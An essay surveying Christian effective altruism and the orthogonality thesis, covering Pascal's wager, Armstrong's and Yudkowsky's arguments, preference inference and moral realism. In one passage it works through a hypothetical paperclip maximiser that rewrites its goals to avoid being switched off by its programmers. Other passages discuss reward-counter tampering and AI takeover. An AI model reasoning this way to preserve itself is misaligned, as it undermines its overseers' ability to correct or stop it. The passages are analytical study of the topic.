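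Whether the majority's choice implies a low k depends on what they think missionaries achieve. At the Mozambican price, $25,000 would pay for about 18 baptisms, so a welfare maximiser who preferred to save the five lives would have to value a baptism at less than 0.28 of a life. At the Japanese price, the same money would pay for less than a hundredth of a baptism, so the maximiser could value a baptism at 500 lives and still choose the charity.

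Non-Christian effective altruists had suggested to Hautala several times that a Christian should put evangelism before everything else, given the value of an eternity in heaven. If Christians reasoned this way, survey respondents who judged actions by their results should have favoured evangelism more than others did. The survey showed no such correlation. Hautala concedes that its questions may have measured that outlook badly, and the respondents were paid survey-takers. But we would also expect this result if many Christians don't treat salvation as a quantity to maximise.

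### A Christian case for preventing extinction

Brennan expects Christians to care less than secular altruists about preventing human extinction. *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener, 2021) argues that Christians should care a great deal, though for different reasons.

The secular argument relies on the number of possible future people. If humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time and each living for a century, there will be 100 million billion future people. Raising the probability of that future by a millionth of a percentage point then adds as much expected welfare as saving a billion lives for certain.

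Riedener's argument does not depend on such a total. He starts from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who thought that human inclinations, including the inclination to have and raise children, reveal what God intends for people. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue, and a species that wiped itself out would permanently fail in that duty. Riedener also thinks self-inflicted extinction would be a sin of pride, because people would have overestimated their control of some dangerous technology and so made a decision about life and death that belongs to God. Extinction would also destroy the most valuable part of the physical creation, since Aquinas held that humans are the only bodily creatures that bear God's image.

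Christians who share a goal can still disagree about whether to work on preventing human extinction, because they disagree about whether God would allow it. Riedener argues that people can trust in God and still take precautions, as they do when they stop at red lights and check their brakes. He finds no firm promise of survival in the Bible, and in the Book of Revelation the nations gather for war just before the earth disappears. Brennan argues that if God is certain to prevent extinction, human efforts to prevent it make no difference, so a Christian should spend the money on something else.

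The utilitarian and Riedener's Thomist would both fund research on pandemics and nuclear war, but they would disagree on other questions. If killing an innocent scientist would reduce the risk of extinction, the utilitarian presumably ought to do it, and the Thomist must not. The utilitarian would choose between preventing extinction and relieving poverty by funding whichever does more good. Riedener thinks that preventing extinction is a duty not to do harm through carelessness, and that no amount of charity elsewhere can make up for neglecting it. The two might also disagree about a future in which humans turned themselves into an artificial intelligence. A utilitarian would judge this future by how well the AI's life went, while Riedener leaves open whether humanity would then have fulfilled its purpose.

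### Whose closeness?

"Closeness to God" defines a utility function only once we specify whose closeness counts. Suppose closeness can be measured, and a believer can live as either a hermit or a missionary. As a hermit, she would reach a closeness of 10 and affect nobody else. As a missionary, she would be too busy to get beyond 6, but a hundred other people would each gain 2. She should be a hermit if she wants only her own closeness, but a missionary if she wants as much closeness as possible for everyone, since 6 + 200 is more than 10. She might also count other people's closeness at some fraction w of her own. She should then be a missionary whenever 6 + 200w is greater than 10, so w only has to exceed 0.02.

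Adding up the gains assumes that a hundred people who each come slightly closer to God matter as much as one person who comes a great deal closer. Morell describes a common view that people are either saved or not saved, permanently. If so, a small gain that leaves someone short of salvation has no value. Christians who believe in purgatory, a state in which souls are purified after death, can give some weight to smaller steps.

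Her beliefs could also remove the conflict. If serving others is what brings a person closest to God, she might reach 12 as a missionary, and the same life would then be best for both goals. A hermit may believe that his prayers help the whole world. On Riedener's reading, Aquinas lets some people remain celibate to contemplate the truth while others have children. When a goal belongs to humanity as a whole, different people may need to do different things to serve it.

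Churches disagree about how people come to be saved, and the means an agent should choose depend on which doctrine it accepts. *Is effective altruism a biblical requirement for salvation?* collects texts that seem to impose different conditions. In Matthew 25, those who refused to help the needy go to eternal punishment, and according to the Letter of James, faith alone is not enough. In Mark's Gospel, however, Jesus promises salvation to whoever believes and is baptised. An agent that believed good works were necessary would encourage people to give to charity. One that thought faith was enough would pay for preachers, and one that thought baptism was necessary would make sure the preachers could baptise.

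Strict predestination is the doctrine that God has already settled who will be saved. If nothing anyone does affects the probability of salvation, an agent that wants only the salvation of others is indifferent between the mission and the paperclip factory. Real believers in predestination don't behave like this. In the comments on *S-risk for Christians*, a man who grew up in a Calvinist church that taught predestination recalls that its members took evangelism very seriously. They evangelised because they had good news to share and believed that God works through people, though nobody told them that their efforts might change where someone spent eternity.

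### When the prize is infinite

So far k has been finite, but many Christians would call salvation infinitely valuable. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal built his famous wager on this in the seventeenth century. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, sets it out as a choice between wagering for God, which means living for the rest of one's life in a way that fosters belief, and not doing so. If God exists, wagering for him earns an infinite reward, and every other result has some finite value. Let p be the probability that God exists, and f the value of having wagered for him if he doesn't. The expected utility of wagering for God is

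$$p \times \infty + (1-p) \times f = \infty$$

This is infinite for any p above zero. Pascal took the expected utility of wagering against God to be finite, so he concluded that everyone should wager for God.

Hájek argues that even if every premise of Pascal's wager is true, it doesn't follow that you should wager for God. You could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. So does wagering for God only if your lottery ticket wins. Even a person who goes for a beer instead has some chance of ending up a believer, and any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected utility. Nearly every action therefore has the same expected utility, so practical reasoning can't help you choose between them.

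If each person brought to God is worth infinitely much, the God agent couldn't use expected value to rank its three projects. The nets and the mission would both have infinite expected value, and so would the paperclip factory, since one of its workers might find God.

One natural reply to the objection from coin tosses is that someone whose coin lands tails faces the same wager again and has the same reason to toss again. Monton rejects the objection in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*. Hájek also discusses George Schlesinger's rule of choosing, among actions of infinite expected utility, the one that makes the prize most probable. He finds the rule plausible but notes that it is an extra principle that Pascal never used. He tries four ways of rebuilding the argument himself, one of them with surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole. These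 versions distinguish the coin toss from the outright wager, but he thinks they fail for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* records another way out, which is that there are infinitely many possible gods and each deserves only an infinitesimal probability.

Schlesinger's rule would let the God agent rank its projects again, but with the result that Richards feared. A project that raised one person's chance of salvation by one in a trillion would rank above ending malaria, and the lives saved would matter only as a tie-breaker. Such an agent also breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, because it finds no gamble between salvation and the worst outcome exactly as good as a long and healthy life. It prefers the gamble if the chance of salvation is above zero, however small, and prefers the long and healthy life if the chance is zero.

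Secular goals can run into similar trouble. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, points out that the universe may well contain infinitely many happy and unhappy people. If so, theories that add up everyone's welfare seem to imply that nothing anyone does matters. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, finds a problem even when every outcome has a finite value. Suppose a game is worth 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value would be the sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, but the same terms can give any total when added in a different order, so the game has no expected value. Wilkinson argues that the value of humanity's future may be like this, though he thinks a stronger theory of expected value could make comparisons possible again.

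### Commands, worship and friendship

A Christian might think this whole approach treats God in the wrong way. Hautala and Roser give several reasons why the Christian tradition fits a maximising scheme badly. One is that God's commands forbid some actions regardless of what they would achieve. In his Letter to the Romans, Paul rejects doing evil so that good may come.

Suppose the missionaries could double their conversions by faking a miracle. An agent that maximised conversions would fake it. We could subtract a large amount of utility for each deception, but enough conversions would outweigh any finite penalty. An infinite penalty would bring back Hájek's problem, because every plan carries some risk of deception and would therefore score minus infinity. Removing the forbidden actions first and ranking the rest works better. The agent can use means-end reasoning to rank the actions, but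 not to decide which ones to remove.

*S-risk for Christians*, which reads partly as satire, illustrates what can happen without such limits. It proposes that Christians make preventing hell their top priority, and one measure it lists is encouraging human extinction, since fewer people would exist to be damned.

Some Christians have still been maximisers. William Paley, an English clergyman whose 1785 textbook was widely used at Cambridge, held that God wants everyone to be happy, so obeying God and promoting happiness require the same actions. His followers can also say that an all-knowing God chose his rules for their good results, even where humans can't see them. Hautala and Roser think this is hard to refute from scripture and equally hard to support. They know of no prominent thinker since the eighteenth century who has clearly been both a Christian and a utilitarian.

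Maximising is also only one way to respond to something good. People honour what is sacred and try not to defile it, but they don't try to produce as much sacredness as they can. In Matthew's Gospel, a woman pours a jar of expensive perfume over Jesus, and his disciples complain that she could have sold it and given the money to the poor. Jesus defends her. Richards thinks the story should make any Christian hesitate to adopt effective altruism uncritically. Hautala and Roser think it counts less against the disciples' reasoning than it seems to, since Jesus accepts their concern for the poor and treats the occasion as exceptional.

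They mention that one could describe all these responses as maximising one's share in God's goodness. That description gives no guidance until someone can say how much of God's goodness each action would bring. It would fit the woman whether she poured the perfume or sold it, just as the claim that everybody is selfish fits whatever people do.

Closeness to God is also a relationship, so it depends partly on God. *All the Lives You Can Change*, as Brennan quotes it, describes faith as a gift from God and says there is "no button to press" that produces a conversion. Brennan is unconvinced, arguing that many causes effective altruists support are just as hard to control or measure, and that God might have chosen a particular evangelist as his means of saving someone. Maximizing expected utility also doesn't require control over the outcome. A man who proposes marriage can't control the answer,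 but he can still judge that asking gives him a better chance than keeping quiet.

Calculation is a bigger problem when it changes the result. Hájek mentions William James's objection that God might not reward people who believe in him only for the sake of the reward. Friendship has the same difficulty. Hautala and Roser note that it is hard to form a deep friendship while constantly weighing its costs and benefits. The probabilities in P would then depend on why the agent acts as well as on what it does. A consistent maximiser could respond by treating a whole way of life as a single action. It might calculate that the best plan is to pray, go to church and stop calculating, and it would then give up the method because of that result.

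Many believers limit where they use the method. EA for Christians, a group within the movement, reports that some of its members use effective altruism to fight disease and poverty but support missions separately. Brennan agrees that the Bible commands both aid to the poor and evangelism, so Christians can't devote everything to either one. Morell uses reason and evidence by default but would obey the Holy Spirit if it clearly told him what to do, which he says hasn't happened yet. Richards takes it as given that he is called to mercy, and he tries to do it as well as he can because it is an act of worship.

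With separate budgets, the nets never compete with the mission for money, and nobody has to put a number on k. Somebody still has to set the size of each budget, and a maximiser would want to calculate that too. Richards decides by what he believes God has called him to do. He gives most of his donations to his local church because he trusts that God has called him to that church and community.

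## Why think that any goal can be joined to any level of reasoning skill?

Believers and atheists may want different things, but they are all human, and human goals may be a small sample of the possible ones. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis covers all possible agents. He calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". If we drew a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, nearly every point would represent an agent that could exist. For example, a brilliant agent could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

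Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, so wanting something pointless doesn't make an agent less intelligent. But the definition alone doesn't show that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. Planning well might require caring about certain things, such as truth or other minds, in which case many of those combinations would be impossible.

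Bostrom writes "more or less any" goal because he allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. To count as having a goal, a system also has to connect the goal to its decisions, which takes processing power. An intelligent agent that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Stuart Armstrong says in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. Others are too unwieldy to use, such as a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to consult. Armstrong sets both kinds aside. He also points out that anyone can make an agent worse at reasoning, so the thesis needs an argument only for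 highly intelligent agents. He claims that such agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. These include the paperclip maximiser's goal, because it is simple and has nothing to do with intelligence.

### If beliefs can motivate on their own

An opponent might argue that any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that some things are good, and that this belief would make the agent pursue them. This argument fails if Hume was right that no belief can motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume, so he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate on their own.

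An agent might have a desire strong enough to overrule its moral beliefs. Suppose its belief that people matter gives a weight of 5 to sparing a town, while its desire for paperclips gives a weight of 500 to turning the town into a factory. The agent builds the factory, and its belief that people matter hasn't made it any worse at planning.

Or an intelligent agent might never form moral beliefs. It would have to predict what people do, including what they do because they think something is wrong, but perhaps it could do this without itself thinking anything is wrong.

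Finally, Bostrom suggests that a system could be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. It would still search for actions that lead to some result, but a theory of how beliefs motivate people wouldn't apply to it.

Bostrom gives each of these suggestions only a sentence or two, and he doesn't show that such agents could exist. Armstrong tries to show this by describing how to construct them.

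### From ideal agents to buildable ones

Armstrong starts with agents that have unlimited computing power. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The procedure is the same whatever the reward is for. If we can measure progress towards a goal, we can turn that measurement into a reward, and AIXI will pursue the goal.

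Strictly speaking, AIXI pursues the reward and not the paperclips. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky points out that AIXI-tl, a version with limited computing time, can have goals only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to give it a goal about diamonds in the world. An AIXI that received a reward for each paperclip might get more reward by tampering with the counter. Yudkowsky doesn't count this against the thesis, which requires only that some design can have the goal.

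AIXI is also impossible to build, because no computer could do its calculations, and the computable versions need absurd amounts of computing power. Christiano (2015), an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the thesis was supposed to cover a dumb search on an enormous computer or only agents that use their resources efficiently. AIXI does not support the thesis about efficient agents. Christiano thought this version made more sense, but that being 99 per cent confident of it would be "clearly crazy".

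To close this gap, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like being with goal G whose task is to design an agent that could exist in our world and would achieve G as well as possible. The being itself is impossible, but if it could succeed in the thought experiment, the agent it designs is possible.

Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some goal G, no agent that pursues G efficiently can exist in the real world. The imaginary designer would then fail to build one, as would any alien society, or a human society that spent a million years on the problem with huge resources and every incentive. Training and evolution could not produce one either. Even a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve G itself, since Armstrong treats the society as one more agent. He finds this last claim especially hard to square with human nature. But he admits that all these claims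 follow from the initial denial, so the list shows how much a denier is committed to without adding independent evidence.

A denier could answer that the best tool for achieving G might not want G. The designer, who wants paperclips, might find that the best machine it could build wanted electricity and made paperclips in exchange for it. That machine would be excellent at making paperclips, but they wouldn't be its terminal goal.

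Even if agents with any goal are physically possible, people might be unable to build them. Armstrong assumes that people can build AI systems of roughly human ability and asks which goals those systems could be given. If a system has an explicit utility function, engineers can replace it with any other. Many designs, such as neural networks, have no such component, so he starts from the range of human goals instead. People have been saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and a digital copy of any of their brains would presumably have the same goals. He suggests that engineers could extend this range by rewarding a saintly system for becoming ever more saintly, combining two agents that negotiate a joint goal, or building an agent whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans. He also imagines replacing "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips" in a charity worker's goals,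 though he calls this more speculative.

Armstrong's most ingenious method relies on threats. People threatened with death will work hard at almost anything, and the threat doesn't make them less clever. Armstrong proposes a machine that combines a capable agent, whose overriding goal is to survive, with a simple monitor that punishes the agent when progress towards a goal G stalls. The whole machine then pursues G with all the agent's skill.

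G is only an instrumental goal for the part of the machine that does the thinking. Armstrong can still say that the whole machine has G as a goal because he uses an informal definition: an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever happens, making ice cream is one of its goals. He adds that a humanlike victim would soon adopt G as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors.

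Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman systems, since the process that produces them might allow only some goals. Opponents could claim that it rules out large categories of goals, or, more boldly, that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals. He finds the bolder claim very unlikely. Designers who wanted their machine to have a particular goal would try to stop that goal from changing, and for the claim to be true, they would have to fail even if they saw the change coming. It also isn't clear why failed attempts should all produce the same few goals rather than many different ones.

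He also describes an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions accurately. A less capable agent with goal G could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, and choose the best one for G. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that this is possible would have to say that nobody can build an oracle, or that agents with the wrong goal somehow couldn't use its predictions. In the formula for expected utility, the oracle supplies P and the weaker agent supplies U. The argument assumes that the agent can ask good questions. If the oracle only evaluates plans that it is given, the pair is limited to plans the weaker agent can think of.

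For agents that people could build, Armstrong argues only that high intelligence constrains their possible goals very little. He doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for these agents.

### Making paperclips without pay

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't assume ideal agents. He imagines a being that pays people for paperclips. People could work out how to make paperclips to earn the money, and the payment would give them a reason to start but not the knowledge they need. He concludes that an agent could answer the same questions, and act on the answers, because it wanted paperclips.

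One might object that people would bring other motives to the job, such as curiosity, and that an agent that cared only about paperclips might never have studied electromagnetism. Yudkowsky replies that a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would study it anyway, because it could see, as we can, that doing so would eventually lead to more paperclips. This is convincing for an agent that already plans well, but less so for a beginner, since a child explores long before it can calculate what exploring is worth. A paperclip maximiser might need something like curiosity to become intelligent, even if it could do without it afterwards.

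Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that, for any goal, some possible agent pursues it effectively. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because having the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. If a paperclip maximiser could exist only with a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, the weak form would be true but the strong form would be false, since a superintelligence without the blind spot could make paperclips more effectively if it were paid to.

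Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. No amount of money would help, so these goals aren't evidence against either form of the thesis. But Yudkowsky makes this exception only for the difficulty of getting results in the outside world. If an agent had special trouble continuing to want paperclips as it rewrote its own code, this would be evidence against the strong form. He reports that Christiano gives some probability to the idea that only certain goals would stay stable in powerful systems, and that goals friendly to humans might not be among them.

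Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use "weak" and "strong" differently. They define the weak form as the claim that for more or less any combination of goal and intelligence, there is some environment where the two are compatible, and the strong form as the claim that they are compatible in every environment. They accept the weak form and offer counterexamples to the strong one, in which an agent gives up part of its goal to win others' trust.

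We can illustrate one case from Miller and his co-authors with invented numbers. A paperclip maximiser expects to make 1,000 paperclips if its programmers leave it running, but there is a 90 per cent chance that they will switch it off, so its expected total is 100. Promising to look after them would not help, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. If it instead rewrites its utility function to give their wishes equal weight, in a way they can verify, they will leave it running and it will make 500 paperclips. That is more than 100, so it should make the change by its original standard. A less intelligent agent might not think of this, so the agent's final goal would depend on its intelligence. Miller and his co-authors think that under fierce competition, agents that began with quite different goals might end up with almost the same one.

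Their cases require that others can at least partly observe the agent's goal and are powerful enough to matter to the agent. An agent that dominated its surroundings would have no reason to bargain, and they think the thesis holds in full for such an agent. Their argument is about which combinations of goal and reasoning skill would last, while Armstrong claims only that the combinations can exist. He explicitly avoids claiming that agents can move freely between them.

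### What could exist and what people will build

We can't infer from these arguments what goal a future machine will probably have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "orthogonality" is a poor name for a claim about mere possibility. The word can suggest the much stronger claim that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated. No law of nature prevents a jockey from being seven feet tall, but if we hear that someone is a jockey, we can still guess that he is short. Similarly, if the methods that produce intelligent machines also tend to produce certain goals, we might be able to infer a lot about a machine's goals from its high intelligence.

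Yudkowsky's argument from the number of possible minds has the same limit. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, so the claim that some mind has a particular property has that many chances to be true. He admits that the argument would work for almost any property. Engineers don't pick minds at random from these descriptions, so they can't infer from the number of descriptions what kind of mind they are likely to get.

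Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for people who know how to make it intelligent. He thinks a simple goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to give an AI than humanlike values. Armstrong expects the first such systems to come from a particular team with particular methods, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to that team that making a system intelligent isn't enough to make its goals good.

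### Telling goals from beliefs

An engineer who writes an agent's utility function in one file and its planning code in another can change either without changing the other. But someone who sees only the agent's choices may not be able to separate its goals from its planning, even if the agent is perfectly rational.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in each gamble as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's choices satisfy certain conditions, we can represent them by both a utility function and a set of probabilities. But observers can't work out an agent's beliefs from its bets alone, as Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. The probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whichever state of the world it occurs in, and the agent's choices can't confirm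 this assumption.

Imagine a paperclip maximiser that doesn't know whether the universe will have a short life or one twice as long. Its paperclips last as long as the universe does. It is indifferent between 100 paperclips if the universe is short-lived and 100 paperclips if it is long-lived. An observer who thinks that the agent cares about the number of paperclips will conclude that it gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. But on Yudkowsky's definition, the maximiser cares about the number of paperclips multiplied by the time each one lasts. A paperclip then counts twice as much in the long-lived universe, and the agent's probability for the long-lived universe must be 1/3, because

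$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1$$

Both interpretations predict the same choice for every bet in paperclips on how long the universe will last, so more of these bets won't help the observer decide between them.

The trick works for any probabilities. Let p(s) be the probability of state s on one interpretation, and u(x) the utility of an outcome x. Choose any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and multiply the utility of x in state s by p(s)/q(s). Then

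$$p(s) \times u(x) = q(s) \times \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x)$$

Every term in the expected utility stays the same, so every choice does too. The observer can recover the product of probability and utility but can't separate the two. Describing the outcomes in more detail doesn't solve the problem. If "a paperclip in a long-lived universe" and "a paperclip in a short-lived universe" are different outcomes, no bet can deliver the first in the short-lived universe, so we can't compare the two outcomes' values within a single state.

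The observer could learn more if the agent could affect how long the universe lasts. Suppose there will be 100 paperclips either way, and the agent can make the long life slightly more likely. An agent that only counts paperclips has no reason to do so, but one that cares how long they last does. According to Baccelli, many decision theorists think that choices can reveal beliefs only when the agent has this kind of influence. He disagrees, and argues that the problem is less severe for agents that follow certain rules other than expected utility. Other theorists would ask people what they believe. Beliefs and goals are still different things, but an observer needs more than a record of bets to tell them apart.

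### Telling goals from mistakes

So far the observer has known that the agent is rational. Human beings often aren't, and an observer who has to allow for mistakes faces a harder problem, even with full knowledge of how the world works. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that takes any reward function and produces a policy, and it includes all the agent's biases as well as its skill. An observer who has seen the agent act in every possible situation knows its policy π and looks for a pair that satisfies

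$$p(R) = \pi$$

There are far too many such pairs. Consider the woman who gives her sister penicillin, which raises her sister's chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.9. At least three interpretations fit what she does:

| Planner | What she wants | Score for giving | Score for withholding | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest score | Sister alive | 0.9 | 0.3 | Gives it |
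| Anti-rational: takes the lowest score | Sister dead | 0.1 | 0.7 | Gives it |
| Indifferent: ignores the scores | Nothing | 0 | 0 | Gives it |

On the anti-rational interpretation, she wants her sister to die and always picks the worst action for achieving that. Watching her in other situations won't reveal this, because reversing the goal reverses every ranking of actions, and choosing the lowest-ranked action undoes the reversal. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p by −p(R) = p(−R), where R is a reward function. It follows that −p(−R) = p(R), so if a planner and a reward function fit the policy, their negatives fit it too.

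Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy. We could also suppose that an agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, which would make it perfectly rational. Under that assumption, a man who locked himself out of his house would have wanted to be locked out.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They prove that in any reasonable programming language, the negative of a pair is about as simple as the pair, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other. The absurd pairs, such as the agent that wants only to do what it does, are also close to the shortest possible, because a short program can build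 them from the policy.

They also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the pair people would consider reasonable is longer than these. Any account of human biases has to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Such details make the reasonable pair complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and that pair might still be the shortest way to generate it. Their proof about negatives doesn't depend on the conjecture, so even if the conjecture is false, we can't reliably use simplicity alone to distinguish a woman who loves her sister from one who hates her sister and is hopeless at harming her.

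The result could matter a great deal to someone who wants to help the agent. If an assistant has no idea which reward function is right, then for any policy it follows, there is some reward function on which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Looking inside an agent might help us work out what it wants, but it may not settle the question. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. We could say that the switch overrides what the machine wants, frees it to do what it always wanted, or changes what it wants. One reader replied that the question has an answer if the machine really does predict the results of its actions and pick the one with the highest reward, like a chess computer with a function for scoring positions. The post's author answered that a forthcoming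 solution would use this idea. But as the author told another reader, a chess program that holds on to its bishops may want to keep them, or it may want to win and have a faulty estimate of what they are worth. The number in its code is the same in either case. A programmer who knows what the number was for can settle the matter, but humans evolved without any such record, and a system that learns from experience may lack one too.

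People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong's rule about ice cream is one such assumption. Under this rule, we conclude that a machine that always ends up making ice cream wants ice cream, not that it hates ice cream and is very bad at avoiding it.

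## Would a good enough reasoner change its goals?

Armstrong and Yudkowsky argue that a brilliant agent could have almost any goal. But such an agent could also examine its goal and decide it isn't worth having. If every good enough reasoner would give up maximising paperclips on reflection, a brilliant agent could keep that goal only until it reflected on it.

### Discovering what is worth wanting

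Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist can argue that a great intellect would discover moral facts just as it discovers mathematical ones. On this view, a machine clever enough to take over the world would presumably also learn that suffering is bad and that paperclips don't matter, and it would stop making them. Realists can cite people as a partial precedent. Evolution gave people minds that helped them have children, and people have used those minds to question some of the impulses evolution also gave them.

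The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man whose goals seem irrational even though he makes no mistake about the facts. The man cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He knows how much each would hurt and that he would be the one suffering. If his preference is irrational, then perhaps wanting to turn people into paperclips is too, and a fully rational machine wouldn't want it.

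*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) quotes Bostrom's reply that Parfit's man could have "impeccable instrumental rationality, and therefore great intelligence", while lacking a sensitivity to objective reasons that a fully rational agent might need. Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence in this narrow sense, so a realist can accept it and still call the paperclip maximiser irrational. The comparison with mathematics also supports Bostrom, because a machine with false beliefs about arithmetic would miscount its paperclips and its factories might collapse, whereas false beliefs about the value of paperclips would not reduce the number it made.

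Petersen thinks Parfit's man would be bad at getting what he wants. He borrows Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street uses to work out what life would be like for such a person. Suppose an anaesthetic costs Hortense 1, and the pain of an operation without it counts as 10. On Monday she doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, so she books the operation for Tuesday without the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. She could hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but if they charge 3, the anaesthetic is cheaper, so she buys it, as anyone else would.

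Hortense seems to change her goals twice a week, and each version of her has to work against the next. A paperclip maximiser avoids this problem because its goal stays the same. Street defends the rationality of indifference to future Tuesdays, and she imagines a person who could live with it easily because on Tuesdays he feels pain but stays perfectly calm about it. So a paperclip maximiser could reason well about means even if Hortense does not.

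In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) lists three conditions that must hold for moral facts to change a machine's goal. An objectively true morality must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and knowing it must compel the agent to act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and the last contradicts Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act.

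Häggström imagines a machine that wants only to win at the board game Go. It could correctly work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering, and still have no reason to care about either. A comment in the forum discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* similarly describes human ethical reasoning as weighing some desires against others. Someone who hears that it is ethical to buy bananas and paint them purple will ask why, and presumably no answer will persuade her unless it appeals to something she already cares about.

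Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true but gives it a probability above zero. Even if it is true, people might not survive. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that obeyed this morality would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggests that if people could still choose the machine's goal, they might keep the Milky Way for themselves and give up the other hundred billion galaxies.

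### One word for two abilities

In 2021, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. As they state it, the argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise concerns general intelligence, which covers every mental ability people have, while the second concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever one wants. A machine with general intelligence could reason about ethics better than people do, so it might see that its goal was bad.

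Müller and Cannon apply this to the machine that plays Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't go on to realise that killing everyone is bad, or that keeping promises is better than breaking them.

Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent machine could consider any claim that people can, but greater intelligence would make it less likely to accept false ones, such as the claim that the moon consists of green cheese. If the machine takes "better" to mean "leading to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. The machine would reject that claim because it reasons well.

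A realist will object that "better" doesn't mean that, even for a machine that plays Go, and Häggström concedes that his reply fails if the Tall Order is true. But Müller and Cannon's argument then depends on the Tall Order too. The machine may have every ability that people have, including the ability to write a superb essay on ethics, and use them all to win at Go. General intelligence lets it work out more, but its goal changes only if some of its conclusions can motivate it independently of the goal it already has.

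Müller and Cannon also ask whether such a machine would be unable to reflect on its goals, would choose not to, would reflect but never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. Häggström rules out a machine that can't reflect, because that contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He also rules out one that doesn't act on its revised goals, because AI researchers take a machine's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve. He expects that the machine would sometimes reflect, though he doesn't know how often, and that it would rarely revise its terminal goal.

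### Reasoning about ends

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational to the extent that she adopts suitable means to her ends. Some philosophers think practical reasoning includes nothing else. Christine Korsgaard argues that it must include more, because a person has a reason to take the means to an end only if she has a reason to pursue the end. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Joseph Raz similarly argues that a murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him.

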